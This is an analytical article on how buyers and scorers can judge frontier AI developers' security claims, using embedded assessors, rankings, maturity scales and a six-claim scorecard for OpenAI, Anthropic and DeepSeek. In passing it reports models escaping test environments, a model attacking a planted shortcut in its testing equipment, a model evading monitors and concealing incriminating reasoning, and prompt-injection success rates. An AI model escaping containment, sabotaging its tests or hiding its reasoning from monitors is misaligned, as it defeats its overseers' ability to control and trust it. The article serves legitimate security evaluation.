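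However, most of the evidence behind METR's wider conclusions is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its main conclusions freely and listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

None of this work tests whether a thief could copy the weights or whether a web page could hijack a customer's agent, so a developer that cites its embedded assessors has not answered a question about stolen weights. OpenAI's four assessors concentrate on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use, so they can help mainly with claim 5. METR's work at Anthropic is indirectly relevant to claim 4, because Anthropic recommends stronger protection of weights for models that dramatically speed up AI research.

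### What rankings measure

Published rankings compare developers mostly on what they disclose. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades them in an index based partly on a survey the companies fill in themselves. The institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) includes a question about whether a company commissioned outside tests of a model before release. OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model, and said it reports their findings "where possible and relevant".

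Four invented developers show how little the answer reveals about security:

| Developer | What happened | Answer to the survey |
|---|---|---|
| A | Outside testers found only minor problems | Yes, with names |
| B | The same, under a contract that forbids naming the testers | None |
| C | Nobody outside the company tested the model | None |
| D | Outside testers broke the safeguards within an hour | Yes, with names |

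If a scorer gives no credit for missing answers, B ties with C, although B's model did as well as A's. D ties with A and ranks above B. The indicator is still a fair measure of openness, and it puts some pressure on companies to commission tests. But judging how well a model resists attack (claim 2) requires the results of those tests. A low score caused by missing answers leaves that claim unsupported but does not disprove it.

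### Secrecy and confidential review

Developers have a good reason not to publish everything. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information is commercially sensitive and that some would help malicious actors. For example, the fake weights that Anthropic plants as alarms would be useless if it published a list of them.

Confidential review is supposed to protect sensitive details by showing them only to a checker, who publishes a conclusion that outsiders can rely on. Companies already do something similar in mergers, where a small team reads a rival's secrets in a closed environment. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the public redacted reports and giving complete ones to boards, executives and sometimes regulators.

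Sharing secrets with evaluators gives attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Anthropic and OpenAI both reduce this risk by arranging for assessors to work on the developer's own premises and devices.

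The argument about attackers doesn't justify every redaction, though. Anthropic described its November redactions as protecting information that could speed up other AI developers. That may be a legitimate worry, both commercially and because some people fear a faster race, but it is separate from the worry about helping attackers. It helps to ask which reason applies to each gap.

Cotra (2026) argues in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that the science of whether humans could lose control of AI is too immature for auditors to verify companies' claims the way an accountant checks a balance sheet. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk, and researchers can't develop standards from judgements if they can't examine the evidence behind them.

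She is persuasive about that kind of risk, but much of security is easier to check. If a hired team tries for three months to copy the weights and fails, most competent reviewers would agree on what happened, and the public loses little by not seeing the network diagram. Confidential review therefore suits claims 3 and 4 well. It is less convincing when reviewers conclude that some overall risk is "low", because another expert with the same evidence might disagree.

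Even a heavily redacted security report can safely include the dates and product versions it covers, who chose the scope, how many attacks the testers tried, how many worked, and how long repairs took. It should also list what the company refused to show. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors count an unjustified refusal against the company, as financial auditors may already do when a client withholds its books.

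## Scoring a developer's security maturity

Audits, filings and test results each cover only part of a developer's security, so a buyer needs a way to combine them. One common tool is a maturity scale, which rates how well established a practice is.

For example, a developer at the lowest level has no set process for repairing reported flaws, so whoever happens to read a report deals with it. At the second level, the developer has written down who handles reports and how quickly. At the third, every team follows that procedure, including the team rushing out the newest product. At the fourth, the developer also measures how long repairs take. At the fifth, it uses those measurements to improve, such as by giving security fixes their own release slot after finding that they wait too long for one.

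As with a certificate, a high rating makes good results more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

### Two published scales

OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of common software flaws, released its *AI Maturity Assessment* in August 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security guidance, published a second scale, the *AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, in 2026.

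| | OWASP's AI Maturity Assessment | Cloud Security Alliance's AISMM |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0 to 3 | 1 (initial), 2 (repeatable), 3 (defined), 4 (capable), 5 (efficient) |
| Areas | Responsible AI principles, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification, operations | Foundational: governance, organisation management, identity and access, monitoring. Structural: infrastructure, models, applications, data. Procedural: risk and providers, AI-supported development and supply chain, privacy and compliance, incident response |
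| Scoring | Yes-or-no questions for each level | One to three sample objectives per area at each level from 2 upwards |

On OWASP's scale, an organisation reaches a level only if it can answer yes to every question up to and including that level. If it meets some of the criteria for the next level, it gets a plus sign, as in "1+". Each area covers creating a practice and measuring it, according to SecurityCareers.help. Tripwire, a security company, describes Level 1 as ad hoc awareness and Level 3 as fully integrated processes that the organisation keeps improving.

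The Cloud Security Alliance chose objectives that separate one level from the next, so some of the lower ones are deliberately modest. An organisation might reach Level 2 by reconciling three information sources by hand, even though that is a poor long-term arrangement. The alliance also warns against aiming for Level 5 everywhere, because the last step is expensive and often reduces risk very little. It considers Levels 3 to 4 a reasonable target for many enterprises in most areas.

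Neither scale fits a frontier developer well. The alliance's model rates a company's programme for using AI safely, and the alliance says explicitly that this rating doesn't show whether a particular AI project is secure. Neither scale has an area devoted to containing a model that attacks its surroundings, or to whether security can stop a release. Someone judging a developer can borrow the idea of levels but should apply it to the six claims.

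### Why self-scoring fails

Companies usually fill in these scales themselves. The consultancy Software Improvement Group (2023) warned that self-assessment is "less accurate and typically too positive". It can also be too harsh. A team that tracks security training in a shared spreadsheet might mark itself down for not owning a "training management system", then buy one it doesn't need. The *Assessment Guide* for OWASP SAMM, the general software scale that OWASP adapted for AI, recommends combining self-assessment with independent expert assessment.

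In an extreme case described by the US Department of Justice, the defence contractor MORSE reported a score of 104 for its security controls in January 2021, on a scale from −203 to 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its real score was −142, a difference of 246 points. MORSE later agreed to pay to settle allegations of cybersecurity fraud.

Most contractors are presumably more honest than that, but many doubt their own scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports on a survey of 302 contractors using the same kind of score. The average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score fell from 89% to 65%. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells compliance services and benefits from such doubts. The US government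 had planned to require outside assessments from November 2026 but suspended the plan in July.

The usual remedy is to require a record behind every score. SANS Institute's *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), a questionnaire from a security training organisation, tells companies to give themselves at most 2 out of 5 for anything they can't document. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) recommends a stricter rule, which leaves the score blank unless a named person can produce the record within one business day. Cycode sells software that generates such records, but the rule works without it. For example, a developer that says it monitors every test run could produce a list of last month's runs and the monitor's status during each.

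### Scoring rules for the six claims

The worked example here uses public evidence because an outsider can't demand a developer's records on a day's notice. A claim scores 0 if the evidence shows that the practice is missing or improvised, or that it keeps failing and the developer hasn't shown a working fix. The rules for the other scores differ by claim.

| Claim | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
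|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits on untrusted text | The limits depend on a model's judgement or on settings the customer must change | By default, a fixed rule or a person's approval comes before every serious action | Tests also show that a fooled model can't get past the limits |
| 2. Resistance to attack | The developer publishes results only for fixed lists of attacks | It publishes results for attackers who adapt | Outsiders who put in similar effort get similar results |
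| 3. Data, code, suppliers and repairs | The developer fixes reported flaws, but lapses show gaps in its controls | The controls have no known gaps, and records can trace training data | An outsider has tested the records and timed the repairs |
| 4. Model weights | The developer describes controls but not which outsiders they should stop | It names a class of attacker and describes controls against it | A team with that class's skills has tried to copy the weights and failed |
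| 5. Containment | Isolation and monitoring exist, but models have recently got past them | The developer has attacked its current environment, and no model has got all the way out | An outsider's test gives the same result |
| 6. Delaying a release | The developer has a written rule, or has stopped work only after harm | It has delayed or restricted a release before any known harm | Records of ordinary launches, checked by an outsider, show the same |

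Test results count only for the version the developer tested. Evidence about a company's general practices counts for two years. Each score also has an evidence grade, which is the grade of the weakest evidence required for that score.

Involving an outside evaluator isn't enough to earn the top grade, "verified". METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol independently, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, so the result doesn't qualify. Gray Swan's test of GPT-6 Astra also counts only as tested by the developer, because OpenAI collaborated on it and published the result.

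If the scorer finds no usable public evidence, the cell stays blank and could stand for any score from 0 to 3. For example, a developer with 9 points on four scored claims, plus two blanks, has a total between 9 and 15 out of 18.

### Scores for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek

The scores for test results apply to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, both from September 2026.

| Claim | OpenAI | Anthropic | DeepSeek |
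|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits on untrusted text | 1, tested: the agent asks for approval by default, but the model decides when | 1, tested: filters block dangerous actions, but attackers can fool filters | Blank: no evidence on default powers |
| 2. Resistance to attack | 2, tested: publishes results against adaptive attackers | 2, tested: publishes results against adaptive attackers | Blank: the outside test covers an older model |
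| 3. Data, code, suppliers and repairs | 1, documented: a second supplier attack came before it had finished its repairs | 1, documented: fixed reported flaws, but exposed the same product's code twice | 1, verified: quickly closed an open database |
| 4. Model weights | 1, documented: describes encryption and access controls, but names no class of outsider | 2, documented: names attackers without state backing and lists controls | Not applicable: publishes its weights |
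| 5. Containment | 1, documented: rebuilt its environment after two escapes | 1, documented: cut off live internet after models acted on real websites | Blank: no evidence on its test environment |
| 6. Delaying a release | 2, documented: slowed Astra before any known harm by it | 2, documented: held back Mythos before any known misuse | Blank: no known policy or delay |
| Total | 8 out of 18 | 9 out of 18 | 1 to 13 out of 15 |

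OpenAI's score on claim 1 needs explaining, because Astra does ask for approval before some purchases and messages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the agent receives this policy as instructions, so the model has to recognise when they apply. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions. It cut unauthorised transactions from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks were no rarer (4.3% without it and 4.5% with it). The tasks were deliberately difficult, so rates in ordinary use are probably lower. Still, a fixed rule that blocked every unapproved payment would have brought the rate of unauthorised transactions close to zero.

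OpenAI also kept a large training run on hold until 28 August, when its new security requirements were in place, but a pause in training doesn't raise the score on claim 6.

DeepSeek's blanks mean only that the scorer found nothing usable. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not DeepSeek. Nine of the policies set conditions for halting a model's deployment. DeepSeek could have such a rule internally or have published one since, and a scorer who searched its Chinese-language documents might fill some of the blanks.

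A total of about half the maximum is less alarming than it looks. OWASP SAMM's *Benchmark Report* gives an average of 1.44 out of 3 across 30 assessments by outside experts, mostly of multinational companies. OpenAI averages 1.3 per claim here and Anthropic 1.5. The scales differ too much for a close comparison, but an average between one and two is evidently normal for a large company.

### What the ranges mean for a ranking

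Claim 4 doesn't apply to DeepSeek, so a fair comparison of all three developers has to leave out that claim. OpenAI and Anthropic then tie at 7 out of 15. DeepSeek's score could be anywhere from 1 to 13, so we can't rank it above or below either of them on this evidence.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on the full scale is also weak. Anthropic leads only because it names the attackers it plans to stop, which makes its promise easier to check but doesn't show that its weights are harder to steal. A ranking is reliable only if one developer's lowest possible total is higher than the other's highest, and if the order would stay the same when a reasonable reader scored any one cell differently.

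Some published scorecards avoid ranges by counting missing evidence as zero. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, using what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, because 11 companies scored zero and the other five earned about half of the available points.

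Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company might keep its promises without publishing any evidence, so their scores, like the Future of Life Institute's, measure openness better than security. Some of the companies that scored zero aren't mainly model developers, so they may have few weights to protect. The same method would give DeepSeek 1 point out of 15, the lowest score of the three developers here, mostly because the scorer couldn't find published evidence.

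A buyer doesn't have to assume that DeepSeek's sandbox is secure, though. A hospital that needs evidence of containment can reject a supplier that offers none, even if it doesn't know whether the supplier's sandbox is weak.

### How a total can mislead

Claim 2 shows that a scale can easily reward disclosure over security. OpenAI and Anthropic both get two points for publishing their results, but those results are very different. On similar sets of about 1,800 attacks from Gray Swan's contests, attackers with 15 attempts beat OpenAI's Astra 8.5% of the time and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 1.0% of the time. The test conditions probably don't explain the gap, because Astra had safeguards on while Fable 5.1 ran without its protections against prompt injection. A buyer can correct for this by setting a maximum acceptable attack success rate before looking at any developer's figures. With a limit of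 5%, for example, OpenAI would lose a point.

Scoring can also penalize developers for reporting incidents. OpenAI's containment score depends heavily on escapes it described in detail. If nobody outside had heard of them and OpenAI had published nothing else on containment, the cell would be blank and its total would be 7 to 10 instead of 8. Anyone who looked only at the top of that range would think OpenAI's security was better. DeepSeek's blank on the same claim could mean that its barriers have always held, or that nobody has checked. Anthropic found its earliest incidents only when it reviewed old transcripts. A judge should therefore ask every developer how it searches for escapes, how many runs it has searched, and how many escapes it found.

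An average can hide one fatal weakness. A developer could score three points on every claim except the protection of its weights, where it scores zero. Its total would be 15 out of 18, yet an ordinary criminal might be able to copy its best model. The SANS Institute limits this problem with a rule that a company's overall stage can't be more than one above its lowest area. Applied to the six claims, this rule would cut the developer's overall score from 2.5, its average, to 1.

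That cap makes no difference to OpenAI or Anthropic, because neither has a zero. Buyers do better to set a minimum score for each claim that matters to them. A law firm about to connect an agent to its mailbox might insist on two points for claim 1, and neither company would qualify. A government worried about espionage would look at claim 4, where none of Anthropic's points cover theft by another state.

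Evidence from an older model can make a developer's current security look worse or better than it is. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts beat GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, 27.0% of the time, about three times Astra's rate. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted a tempting shortcut in the testing equipment. Sol made a serious attack on it in 55.4% of cases, and Astra never did. But Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. A monitor that caught Sol's misbehavior might miss Astra's, so results from the older model could make OpenAI's monitoring look better than it is.

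Outside assessments also become outdated. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The assessment period ended on 16 March, eight weeks before OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes on the company's package service.

The scores above have the same weakness. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and until a buyer reads that model's test results, claim 2 is blank and Anthropic's total is 7 to 10. A scorer who ignored the version rule and used the US government's 2025 test would probably give DeepSeek 0 on claim 2, which would lower the top of its range from 13 to 10 because of a model more than a year old.

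### One cell, scored by a critic and a defender

Two careful people could apply the same rules to OpenAI's containment and disagree by two points.

A critic would give it 0, arguing that the practice keeps failing and that no one has shown a repair to work. Models escaped twice, the second time after repairs, and OpenAI then found new paths to the internet when it tested its offline environment. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

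A defender would give it a 2, because both escapes happened in environments that OpenAI has since replaced, and the later paths were found through attacks that the company ordered so it could close them. The defender might add that Astra left the planted shortcut alone, but this argument is weaker because a barrier that a model doesn't attack hasn't been tested. OpenAI also warns that the result covers only two planted services in unusual conditions.

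The critic's score would lower OpenAI's total to 7, and the defender's would raise it to 9, level with Anthropic. OpenAI's complete log of its models' attacks on the current training environment would show which score is right. If no attack got through every layer, the defender's score is right. If one did, and OpenAI kept training its strongest models while the path stayed open, the critic's score is right. If OpenAI closed the path before training resumed, the score of 1 stands. An outsider would need to confirm that the log is complete, since any missing entry would probably help OpenAI.
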